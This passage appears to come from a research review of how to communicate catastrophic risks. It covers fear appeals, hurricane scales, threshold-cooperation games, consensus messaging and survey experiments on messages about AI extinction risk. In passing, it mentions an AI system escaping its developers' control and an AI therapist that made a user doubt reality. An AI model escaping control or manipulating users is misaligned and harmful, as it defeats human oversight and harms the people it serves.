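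In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged the causes separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. The gap was smaller when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found a related error with fault trees for a car that will not start. When they left out whole branches, people moved far too little of those branches' probability to "all other problems". Readers of a fault tree for AI may likewise underestimate the probability of whatever the analyst groups under "other".

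All this concerns alternative routes to an outcome. In a chain of necessary steps, such as Carlsmith's six premises, each extra step lowers the estimate if the reader multiplies the probabilities, but many people don't. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that one group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland combined with a break in US-Soviet relations than another group gave to the break alone. The break alone can't be less likely, because it includes every case in which both happen. A vivid chain can seem more likely as it grows longer, even though its probability falls.

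Support theory also has exceptions. It implies that a person's probabilities for two hypotheses, one of which must be true, add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100%. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming unlikely examples can lower people's estimates, as when a question about deaths from disease mentions pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis.

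Weak additions can also make goods less appealing. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), each person saw only one set of dinnerware, and those shown 24 intact pieces valued their set more than those shown 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. A report that covers nuclear war and then several speculative dangers may therefore worry people less than one that omits the speculative dangers, even though the longer report describes more risk.

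### What frightened people do

Kim Witte's *extended parallel process model*, published in 1992, explains why people who accept that a danger is real sometimes do nothing about it. It applies to *fear appeals*, messages that try to frighten people into following a recommendation.

1. The reader judges the threat: how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect them (susceptibility).
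2. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, the reader ignores the message.
3. If it seems serious, the reader becomes afraid and judges whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).
4. If efficacy seems high, the reader acts against the danger.
5. If efficacy seems low, the reader tries to get rid of the fear instead.

*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoidance, minimising the threat and rejecting the message among the ways of doing this. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of a driver who decides he can text safely.

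Witte built on earlier work, including a 1965 experiment in which Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students leaflets about tetanus. A more frightening leaflet did not by itself get more students vaccinated. When students also got a map showing the clinic and help planning a visit, the share who went rose from about 3% to 28%.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the broadest test of fear appeals, combined experiments on 248 samples containing 27,372 people. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received the more frightening message ended up closer to its recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 for messages with a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for those without one. It was also 0.43 when the message recommended a single action and 0.21 when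 it recommended a repeated one, which suggests that it is easier to persuade people to sign a petition than to campaign for years.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals backfired, and no gain from very frightening messages over moderately frightening ones, though only 21 samples allowed that comparison. Messages that stressed only the severity of the threat had no clear effect on behaviour (95% interval from −0.08 to 0.42). Warnings about extinction rely heavily on severity, so this result matters more for them than the overall average does.

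Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two kinds of efficacy separately across 158 comparisons. Messages had an effect of 0.35 on intentions and behaviour when they stated that the recommended action works, and 0.18 when they did not. Telling people that they could carry out the action made no difference, but the evidence for this is limited because only one of the 84 manuscripts varied self-efficacy on its own.

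About 80% of these messages concerned health. The 11 comparisons on environmental topics, the nearest to existential risk, had an average effect of 0.06, against 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues had reported 0.24 for the environment and society, but their figure included attitudes, which may move more easily than plans and deeds. (The two analyses also used different methods and samples.)

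Other psychologists dispute the positive results. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In the six that qualified, a threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), by Kok and colleagues, concluded that the evidence does not support positive effects of fear appeals. In *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, White and Albarracín (2018) replied that laboratory experiments do show changes in behaviour.

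Much of this dispute is about which studies count. The larger analysis has far more data than the six experiments, but it compares messages with and without efficacy statements across studies that may differ in other ways. The six experiments isolate the combination of threat and efficacy that Witte's theory is about.

There is still little evidence on behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated. An experiment in *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* found that a more threatening article did not strengthen people's intentions to follow health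 measures. This was a weak test because the article barely raised their sense of threat, from 16.53 to 16.86 on the study's scale.

Both camps agree that fear works better with a credible remedy. They disagree about whether fear does anything useful without one.

### Whether a bare indicator supplies efficacy

"Eighty-five seconds to midnight" and a p(doom) of 10% both describe a threat without offering a remedy. A temperature limit is slightly better because it gives people a goal, though no means of reaching it. The Clock's hands have sometimes moved backwards, which implies that the danger can fall, but only to readers who know that history. If Witte's model is right, an indicator on its own should frighten people and leave many of them looking for ways to stop feeling afraid.

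A detailed account doesn't guarantee efficacy either. The false-alarm model gives governments a remedy, which is to keep missile submarines farther away, but the Carnegie Endowment's experts often had none to suggest. A reader who learns about six routes to war but no remedy has more to fear and still doesn't know what to do about it.

Efficacy is therefore separate from the number of variables, and a sentence about a remedy could accompany either a clock or a fault tree. It is harder to convince citizens that they have a part in the remedy. People can choose to get vaccinated, but only a government can withdraw a submarine, so they need to believe that enough others will join them and that a government will respond. Psychologists call this belief *collective efficacy*. Health experiments rarely test it, though some experiments that use fearful and hopeful articles about AI come closer.

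### Large numbers of deaths

Concern grows much more slowly than the number of deaths. In a 1993 survey, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Critics pointed out that the survey described even the largest number as about 2% of the birds, so all three losses may have sounded small. In other surveys, people have offered more when the benefit is larger, but seldom in proportion.

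The same thing can happen with human lives. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found in 1997 that people valued saving 4,500 refugees more highly when the camp held 11,000 than when it held 250,000. Evaluability could explain this, because the share of a camp saved is easier to judge than the number saved. *General Evaluability Theory* extends Hsee's idea into a general account of when people respond to the size of a value.

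A table of casualties would therefore do little to convey the difference between 80 million deaths and 8 billion unless it put the two side by side. A single symbol leaves out the numbers, which avoids this problem but also hides the difference. The insensitivity to scale may be weaker for extinction than for a partial catastrophe, because "everyone" is a proportion that anyone can judge.

### Repeated alarms

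A simple indicator is easy to repeat, and people may stop listening. In laboratory work published in 1984, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told participants to expect an electric shock and then cancelled it. They showed less fear at the next warning.

Studies of real disasters disagree about whether false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in areas of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. However, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) surveyed people in South Carolina after two hurricanes that had prompted evacuation orders there but struck elsewhere, and found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left the next time.

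The Doomsday Clock makes no dated forecast, so it can't be proved wrong the way a tornado warning can when no tornado comes. But someone who hears "closest ever" every few years and sees no catastrophe may still treat it as a false alarm. If people are bored by repetition, an account with new evidence each year should hold their attention longer than a clock that moves by a few seconds. But more detail from the same source is unlikely to help if they no longer trust it.

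### Predictions that an experiment could test

The table lists predictions based on these ideas for messages that are otherwise alike in theme, tone and stated severity, except where noted.

| Theory | Change to the message | Predicted result | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | One figure replaces six causes | More attention and recall | People remember both equally well a week later |
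| Evaluability | A range accompanies the figure | Belief and concern depend more on its size | With a range, 1% and 10% cause equal worry |
| Focal points | One public threshold replaces several | More joint action and easier agreement | Groups with several thresholds coordinate just as well |
| Support theory | Separate routes replace one general danger | Higher judged probability | Naming likely routes leaves the estimate unchanged |
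| Extended parallel process model | A workable remedy accompanies a serious threat | More policy support and action | The remedy adds nothing |
| Insensitivity to scale | The death toll rises tenfold | Little extra concern | Concern rises in proportion |
| Warning fatigue | The same alarm recurs | Less attention and belief each time | Responses hold steady |

A study that measured only one outcome could easily misjudge which message works better. Compared with a single figure, six named routes to catastrophe might raise people's estimates of the risk but leave them remembering less of the message. A better experiment would have four groups, each reading either one figure or six causes, with or without the same remedy. If Witte's model is right, neither format should produce much action without the remedy.

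## Experiments comparing simple and detailed warnings

Some of the best evidence on simple and detailed warnings comes from hurricanes, because forecasters can rate the same storm by one hazard or by three. American forecasters rate hurricanes from 1 to 5 on the Saffir-Simpson scale, which depends only on the storm's highest sustained wind speed. But according to *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025), wind causes only about 8% of deaths in American hurricanes, while storm surge (sea water that the storm drives ashore) causes 49% and rain causes 27%. Katrina ranked as a category 3, yet its floods led to more than 1,800 casualties.

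*Adequately reflecting the severity of tropical cyclones* (2021), by Nadia Bloemendaal and colleagues, gives the example of Hurricane Harvey, which counted as a mere tropical storm while it flooded the Houston area with more than 1.5 metres of rain. They proposed a new scale that rates wind, surge and rain separately from 1 to 5, then combines the ratings into one overall category:

1. The overall category is never lower than the highest of the three ratings.
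2. If two hazards share a rating of 3 or more, the overall category is one higher than that rating.
3. The overall category is 6, the maximum, if two hazards rate a 5, or if two rate a 4 and the other a 5.

This is close to the worst-case rule, with an extra point for some storms that are dangerous in two ways. The Saffir-Simpson scale does not account for surge or rain. When wind is the main hazard, the two scales usually agree.

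Mol and colleagues tested the new scale on 4,000 residents of hurricane-prone coastal states, recruited online in autumn 2024. The journal accepted the study plan before the researchers collected data (a *registered report*), so they could not choose their main hypotheses after seeing the answers. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two scales and, separately, to text alone or text with a graphic. This 2 × 2 design shows whether the effect of the scale depends on the graphic. Everyone then read warnings about ten invented storms in random order.

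The warnings for "Hurricane Psi" show the difference. Both gave winds of up to 130 mph, 31 inches of rain and up to 4 feet of surge. On the Saffir-Simpson scale, Psi was a category 3. On the new scale it was a category 5, and the warning also gave the rating of each hazard: 3 for wind, 5 for rain and 1 for surge. (The paper's list of storms puts Psi's wind at 120 mph, which fits a 3 better.)

Both groups therefore had figures for all three hazards, but only the new-scale group could see how much danger each figure indicated. In the terms used for other warnings, the new scale is a composite index with a small dashboard, while the old warning was a single indicator with some raw data.

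### Better understanding, but no general rise in concern

After each warning, participants named the storm's main hazard, rated how likely they were to evacuate, and ticked the precautions they would take at home.

| Average result | Saffir-Simpson scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Main hazard correctly named, out of ten storms | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Intention to evacuate (1 to 5), four storms that the new scale rates at least two categories higher | 4.1 | 4.3 |
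| Intention to evacuate, two storms with the same category on both scales | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Sandbags chosen, out of the same four storms | 3.16 | 3.24 |

The effect on understanding was by far the largest. Wind was the main hazard in only two of the ten storms, so someone who answered "wind" every time would have scored 2, more than the Saffir-Simpson group did. In the new-scale group, many people got all ten right, but a surprising number got none or one. Some storms had two equally serious hazards, and Mol and colleagues accepted only one answer. When they marked more leniently, the average score across everyone doubled from 2.5 to 5, and the new-scale group still did better.

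Intentions to evacuate rose by about 0.17 points for the four storms that the new scale rated much higher, where intentions were already near the top of the five-point range. They fell by about 0.4 points for the two storms with the same category on both scales, a drop that Mol and colleagues had not expected. Across all ten storms, the choice of scale made no clear difference to average intentions. The new scale mostly shifted people's readiness to leave from milder storms to more dangerous ones.

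The results for precautions were weaker. The new-scale group chose sandbags, which help against floods, slightly more often, but the difference (p = 0.009) did not meet the strict threshold of 0.005 that the researchers had set in advance. A regression on all ten storms found that the new-scale group responded more to rain and surge ratings when choosing sandbags. For window protection, which helps against wind, the two groups hardly differed in the four high-rated storms, as predicted.

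People who named rain as the main hazard were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to choose sandbags, after adjusting for how risky they thought the storm was. This supports the idea that understanding a danger leads people to the right remedy. But it is only a correlation, and attentive people may be more likely both to read the warning correctly and to pick sensible precautions.

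The result on understanding probably applies best to existential risk. A person who knows only the Doomsday Clock's setting can't tell which of its dangers matters most, just as a person who knows only a hurricane's Saffir-Simpson category can't tell how bad the flooding will be. Rating each danger separately would presumably help. But the results on evacuation are a reason to doubt that separate ratings would increase alarm, because readers may worry less about the dangers with low ratings.

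The results on behaviour are harder to apply to existential risk. Hurricanes return every year, many participants had lived through one, and anyone with a car knows how to leave. An individual has no equivalent response to a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Even for hurricanes, the study measured only what people said they would do about imaginary storms. Participants also earned a bonus for correct answers, which gave them more reason to read closely than television viewers have.

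### Separating the headline from the breakdown

For Hurricane Psi, the new-scale group saw a 5 and the three hazard ratings, while the others saw a 3. If the new-scale group was more willing to evacuate, either the higher number or the ratings could explain it, and a warning that gave the 5 with no breakdown might have worked just as well. The headline category seems to matter by itself. In an earlier survey by Collins and colleagues, several people in the path of Hurricanes Laura and Sally said they typically evacuate only for a category 3 or higher.

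The two storms with equal categories come closer to isolating the effect of detail. Hurricane Tau, with winds of 120 mph, 8 feet of surge and 8 inches of rain, was a category 3 on both scales. The new-scale group also learned that the surge rated only a 2 and the rain only a 1. Mol and colleagues suggest that 8 feet of surge sounds alarming until someone labels it a 2. Evaluability would predict this, since the rating provides the reference point that a raw figure lacks. It also resembles Hsee's dinnerware experiment, in which a few broken pieces made a larger set less attractive.

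Even this comparison is imperfect, because the new scale goes up to 6 and a 3 may look lower on it than on the old one. Both storms also had strong wind but mild surge and rain, so the result might differ for a storm with several serious hazards.

Adding two groups to the experiment would resolve much of this uncertainty. One would see the new overall category without the hazard ratings, and the other would see the old category with them. Researchers could then compare the effect of a higher overall category with the effect of a breakdown by hazard, the comparison needed to choose between a clock and a list of dangers.

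All participants in the study could also click for three more panels of forecasts, which were the same for both scales. Those who clicked, or who spent longer on the page, identified the main hazard less often. Mol and colleagues think that uncertain people went looking for an answer that others had already found in the opening text, so the panels probably did not cause the confusion. If they are right, a link to a technical report does little to help readers who are confused by the short warning.

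### A danger line that everyone can see

Hurricane warnings help people protect themselves, but reducing an existential risk usually takes joint action, and each party has a reason to leave the work to others. A single threshold might help by acting as a focal point. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied when a threshold makes people cooperate in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*.

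In groups of ten, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played games for real money. Each player had twenty poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each, and could contribute any number to a joint project. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. The chips stood for cuts in emissions and the loss for a climate catastrophe, but the instructions did not mention climate. Before choosing, players proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, and neither was binding.

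Suppose the other nine players contribute 15 chips each, or 135 in all. If the tenth player also contributes 15, she spends €6, gets €0.75 back and avoids the €15 loss. Stopping at 14 would save her a net €0.95 but cost her €15, so she wants to contribute all 15 if she trusts the others to do the same.

If the others contribute nothing, a player's twenty chips cannot reach 150, so she does best to keep them all. Everyone contributing 15 and nobody contributing are both *Nash equilibria*, meaning that no player can do better by changing only her own choice. Excluding a separate €20 payment that kept everyone out of debt, each player ends up with €12.50 in the first case and loses €4 in the second. Everyone prefers the first, so the players have a coordination problem, in which contributing is in each player's own interest if she is confident that the others will contribute too.

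Now suppose that the players know only that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range R chips wide. Once the group's total is inside the range, each further chip lowers the chance of the loss by 1/R. For a loss of X, that is worth X/R on average to the player who contributes it. She also gets the fixed return b. An expensive chip at cost c is worth buying for her own sake only if:

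X/R + b ≥ c, which is the same as R ≤ X / (c − b)

In the game, X is €15, b is €0.05 and c is €1, so the range can be at most about 15.8 chips wide (15/0.95).

Barrett and Dannenberg let the threshold fall anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip costs the player who contributes it €1 and is worth €0.15 + €0.05 = €0.20 to that player, but €2 to the ten players together. The group would do best to contribute all 200 chips, but each player gains by holding back, which makes this a *prisoner's dilemma*. The cheap chips do not change this, because ten from every player bring the total only to 100, where the loss is still certain. In theory, contributions should fall to zero.

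When players knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. Each of the other two failed because one player gave much less than he or she had pledged. When players knew the threshold but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, nine of ten groups contributed too little to have any chance, and the tenth reduced its chance of catastrophe only to 93%. Results were similar when both the threshold and the loss were uncertain.

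Groups with an uncertain threshold gave about 77 chips on average, more than the zero that the theory predicts but less than the 151 given by groups with a known threshold. They gave less even though they had proposed more, an average of 166 chips compared with 152.

Cooperation therefore survived uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be, but collapsed when people were uncertain about what would trigger it. If that holds outside the laboratory, governments can act together without agreeing on whether a danger would kill a tenth of humanity or all of it, but they need to agree on where to stop. A p(doom) of 10% doesn't help them do this, because it is a probability and doesn't specify a stopping point.

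### How much uncertainty a group can bear

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether cooperation breaks down near the predicted limit of 15.8 chips. They added three narrower ranges to the earlier results, again with ten groups of ten for each range.

| Threshold | Value of one more chip to the player who buys it | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average group contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
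|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None | 77 | 18% |

Cooperation collapses when the range of possible thresholds widens from 10 chips to 20, as the theory predicts. With the 145 to 155 range, the six groups that fell short of guaranteed safety still had a 30% to 80% chance of escaping. With the 140 to 160 range, no group had any chance. The closest contributed 139 chips, one fewer than the lowest possible threshold.

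The average threshold was 150 in all five versions, so a headline giving only the best estimate would have been the same for each, even though the groups behaved very differently.

Earlier experiments found that a moderate increase in uncertainty about a threshold made little difference. Those games usually had about five players, who played several rounds and could not communicate. None was designed around a dividing line of this kind, so their results do not directly contradict this one. The figure of 15.8 is specific to this game. A larger loss (higher X) or a cheaper remedy (lower c) would let a group tolerate more uncertainty.

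Other researchers have found the same general pattern. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, all groups succeeded when they knew the threshold. They did particularly badly when they knew neither the threshold nor the probabilities of its possible values. Governments facing AI or a climate tipping point are closer to this second situation, because they don't have a known range of possible thresholds like the one marked on the wheel in the Magdeburg experiment. Players in the threshold uncertainty study did better when some of them showed early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden equally.

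### Real uncertainty and reported uncertainty

The experiments varied how uncertain the threshold actually was, and the players always knew the truth about that uncertainty. The organisers never announced "150" when the real threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200. The results therefore do not support campaigners giving the public one firm number and leaving out the error bars.

If the players had been told that the threshold was 150 chips and had believed it, the group might well have contributed that amount. The real threshold would still have been higher half the time. In those cases, players who had kept every promise would have lost their €15 and had good reason to distrust the next warning. Believing the false number would have left them better off than the groups that gave up, but worse off than a group that contributed all 200 chips.

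Governments are harder to persuade than student players because they have their own scientists. A delegation that knows the threshold is uncertain gains little from a further cut in emissions, whatever figure is announced publicly. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) suggest that negotiators wanted science to set the climate threshold because a politically chosen one would not be credible. On this view, the countries that endorsed a 2°C limit in 2009 and then pledged too little to meet it behaved much as the students did when the threshold was uncertain.

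*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites experimental evidence that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual damage. A warning that gives a limit with its range should therefore work better than one that mentions no limit, though not as well as one that gives a precise limit.

A single number may also help citizens more than diplomats, since protesters can rally behind 1.5°C even if scientists disagree about where the danger starts. The games didn't test this, because each player paid her own contribution and no public watched the bargaining.

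Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing countries' incentives instead of relying on fear of the threshold. A treaty can restrict trade with countries that refuse to join. If the lost trade costs a country more than it saves by staying out, it will want to join once it expects others to, and the dilemma becomes a coordination problem again. Such a treaty does not depend on knowing where the threshold is.

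The games leave out much of real diplomacy. The players were students with equal wealth and equal costs who met once and made one decision, though other researchers have run an experiment with actual climate negotiators. Real countries differ greatly in size, and a few may decide the outcome. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that a large emitter may find it worthwhile to cut its emissions if it expects enough others to cut theirs, because its share could be what prevents the catastrophe. When a danger depends on a handful of governments or companies, they may be less tempted to hold back than ten equal players would be.

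Every version of the game had only one threshold, so the experiments compare a precise indicator with a vague one but do not show what happens when players must watch six thresholds at once.

### Adding a second figure to the first

In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested on 10,527 people whether two statistics about what scientists believe are more persuasive than one. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group read this and also that 88% agree that climate change is a crisis. A control group read neither.

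The numbers below are differences from the control group in standard deviations.

| Outcome | 97% figure alone | Both figures |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree that humans are changing the climate | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Belief that humans are the cause | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Belief that it is a crisis | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 0.04 |
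| Support for public action | 0.02 | 0.02 |

People who read the message learned the statistic, but it barely changed what they wanted governments to do. The effect of 0.47 on estimates means that the average person who read the message gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the control group. For support for public action, the equivalent share is about 51%, and 50% would mean no effect.

The evidence that the 97% message raises worry is modest. The data were about five times as likely if it does as if it has no effect. The data slightly favoured no effect on policy support. Većkalov and colleagues mention an earlier meta-analysis of several kinds of climate message that also found no effect on support for public action, although some American studies have found an effect.

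Adding the 88% figure made no difference to belief in a crisis, worry or policy support. It raised people's estimates of how many scientists see a crisis by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the control group, and made them more confident in those estimates. Before reading anything, participants had underestimated the 97% figure by an average of 12 percentage points but the 88% figure by only 4, so most had little to learn from the 88% figure. Većkalov and colleagues also suspect that 88% is too low to convince people, because it draws attention to the other 12%.

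This experiment compared two numbers with one, which is far from testing a multi-variable model. Both figures describe expert opinion, and neither gives a cause of the danger or a way to reduce it. The extra figure also introduced a more urgent theme, so if number and urgency both helped, the longer message should have had a clear advantage, but it had none. The result is evidence against adding statistics for their own sake. It is weaker evidence about adding causes or remedies, which give readers a different kind of information.

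The messages corrected estimates more among people who trusted climate scientists less and people on the political right, mainly because their first estimates were further from the truth. So the messages did not polarise opinion as some psychologists had feared they would. However, the participants were not typical of their countries, as about 68% had a university degree and 82% lived in towns or cities. A less educated sample might have known less at the start and learned more.

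The method also requires a consensus among experts. The AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament disagreed about the risk of extinction, so a truthful message about their views would have to report that disagreement.

### One piece of advice in several formats

Researchers have compared formats for warnings about a nuclear explosion, which is closer to an existential risk than a hurricane is. *Nuclear weapons risk communication* (Karl and Lytle, 2021) reports a survey experiment run in two rounds on a diverse national sample of US citizens. Participants saw one of four messages on how to survive a detonation, except for a control group that saw none. The formats included an infographic, a television news report and a public service announcement.

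The main advice was to get indoors, because people who flee or set out to find their families risk exposure to radioactive fallout. All four messages made participants less likely to say they would do either. They also improved participants' recall of the advice, their confidence and their acceptance of the message, and people who improved in these ways reported stronger intentions to follow the advice. The infographic was the most effective format.

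That favours a clear presentation, but not necessarily a single indicator, since an infographic can show one number or a dozen steps. An infographic also differs from a news report in length, images and tone, as well as in how much it covers. In the hurricane experiment, adding a graphic to the text did not significantly change evacuation intentions. The results may differ because Mol and colleagues added a picture to a warning that already gave the main facts, while Karl and Lytle compared whole messages in different media.

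All four messages also told people something they could do. Witte's model predicts that such warnings should change intentions, and this one result fits it. However, the messages were about personal survival, and a person can get inside a building without persuading anyone else. Karl and Lytle point out that surviving a single detonation is very different from surviving a nuclear war, so a warning about extinction cannot easily include the kind of advice that made these messages useful.

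People who took part in both rounds showed no sign of becoming less responsive to the warnings. Accepting the message was associated with a larger increase in intention to get inside among these participants than among newcomers. This may reflect who chose to return, but it doesn't support the idea that a second warning automatically weakens the first.

The best message may depend on the reader's age. In Stevens Institute of Technology's *Duck and Cover in the 21st Century*, Karl says that younger Americans need an introduction to the information and more confidence in it. Older Americans already hold beliefs from earlier campaigns, and a new message has to address those beliefs before it can replace them.

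## Experiments with messages about extinction and catastrophe

A few researchers have tested warnings about much larger catastrophes: extinction by AI, worldwide famine after a nuclear war, and severe climate change. Most varied the theme or tone of the message. None changed only the number of causes described, so their results are indirect evidence on whether to use a clock or a causal model.

### Extinction against jobs and children

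In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages about the dangers of AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The messages were similar in length, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The study compared themes and did not test how many causes a warning should name.

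The method was *maximum difference scaling*, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, drawn at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling of the four. On average, each person saw each message about three times, usually beside different rivals. A simple way to score a message is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

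Suppose a message appears 3,500 times, and people choose it as the most compelling 1,100 times and the least compelling 700 times. Its score is (1,100 − 700)/3,500, or about +0.11. A message scores 0 if people choose it as the most compelling as often as the least compelling.

MaxDiff avoids a common problem with rating scales, where many people rate everything highly. It also resembles the choice a campaign faces when it has money for only one poster.

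Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also scored well, and those about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately. People were more likely to pick messages on the other three themes as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

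This ranking compares the messages with each other but doesn't measure how much any of them moves people to act. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores across all 18 messages balance out at about zero. They would look the same whether every message could bring people onto the streets or none could. The study also had no group that saw no messages, and nobody checked whether anyone signed or wrote anything. The extinction messages came last because people found them less compelling than the others, but they could still have a large effect.

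People were also guessing what would move them to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the winning theme, may therefore be better at worrying people than at getting them to sign petitions.

Three messages are a small sample of what could be written on a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. A better-written message might similarly have raised the average for extinction. Weapons of mass destruction scored higher than existential risk, although both themes involve mass death, so vagueness may have put people off more than catastrophe did.

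The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations and want a public movement for stronger rules on AI. That gives them an interest in finding a theme that mobilises people. However, they believe the extinction risk is real and say early warnings moved them to act, so they had no obvious motive to make extinction messages look weak.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the result. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own experience. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate with AI.

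### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Other critics worry that extinction warnings are so effective that they distract people from present harms. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks, an argument that *Big bang, low bar* describes and disputes. If public concern is limited, people who fear extinction could worry less about biased algorithms, misinformation and job losses.

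*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with opening text about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in theme but not in style.

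The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. A ten-point version of the question in the third study gave a less certain result. So a theme can come last in a MaxDiff ranking and still have an effect when compared with no message.

The next table shows how the same extinction headlines affected people's views of present harms, in points relative to the control group.

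| Judgement about present harms | First test | Repeat in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they corrected for this. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 is clearly distinguishable from no effect. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact came close (corrected p = 0.051) and is the one sign of distraction. The fall did not reappear in the third study, which had more participants and asked each one about every kind of outcome.

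In the third study, people in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than an existential catastrophe. Gilardi told the University of Zurich's news service that public debate should not be "either-or".

The results are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss present harms. They are weaker evidence about salience, because people using separate rating scales can rate both dangers highly, while a voter choosing between candidates or an editor filling a front page has to prioritize.

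Critics also often worry about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to research funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A survey can't settle that, and neither can the fact that money and attention flowed to AI while people were talking about extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted investment and the faster development then made people more worried about extinction.

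Trippenbach and colleagues reverse the distraction argument and propose using present harms to build support for rules that would also reduce the risk of extinction. For example, public anger over teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. Governments could later apply the same requirements to more dangerous systems.

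Whether that works depends on how far the remedies overlap. A legislature can respond to anger about chatbots with an age limit, which does nothing about an AI system that escapes its developers' control. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise this danger and say that campaigners would have to deliberately link each harm to wider reform. Such a message would be longer than a slogan about jobs and would have to explain more about causes, and they did not test one.

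### Fear, hope and a remedy

An experiment on tone gives some idea of how describing a remedy changes the effect of a warning about extinction. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of three articles or to a control group. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

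| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk from AI | Highest after the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three articles, with no clear difference between them |
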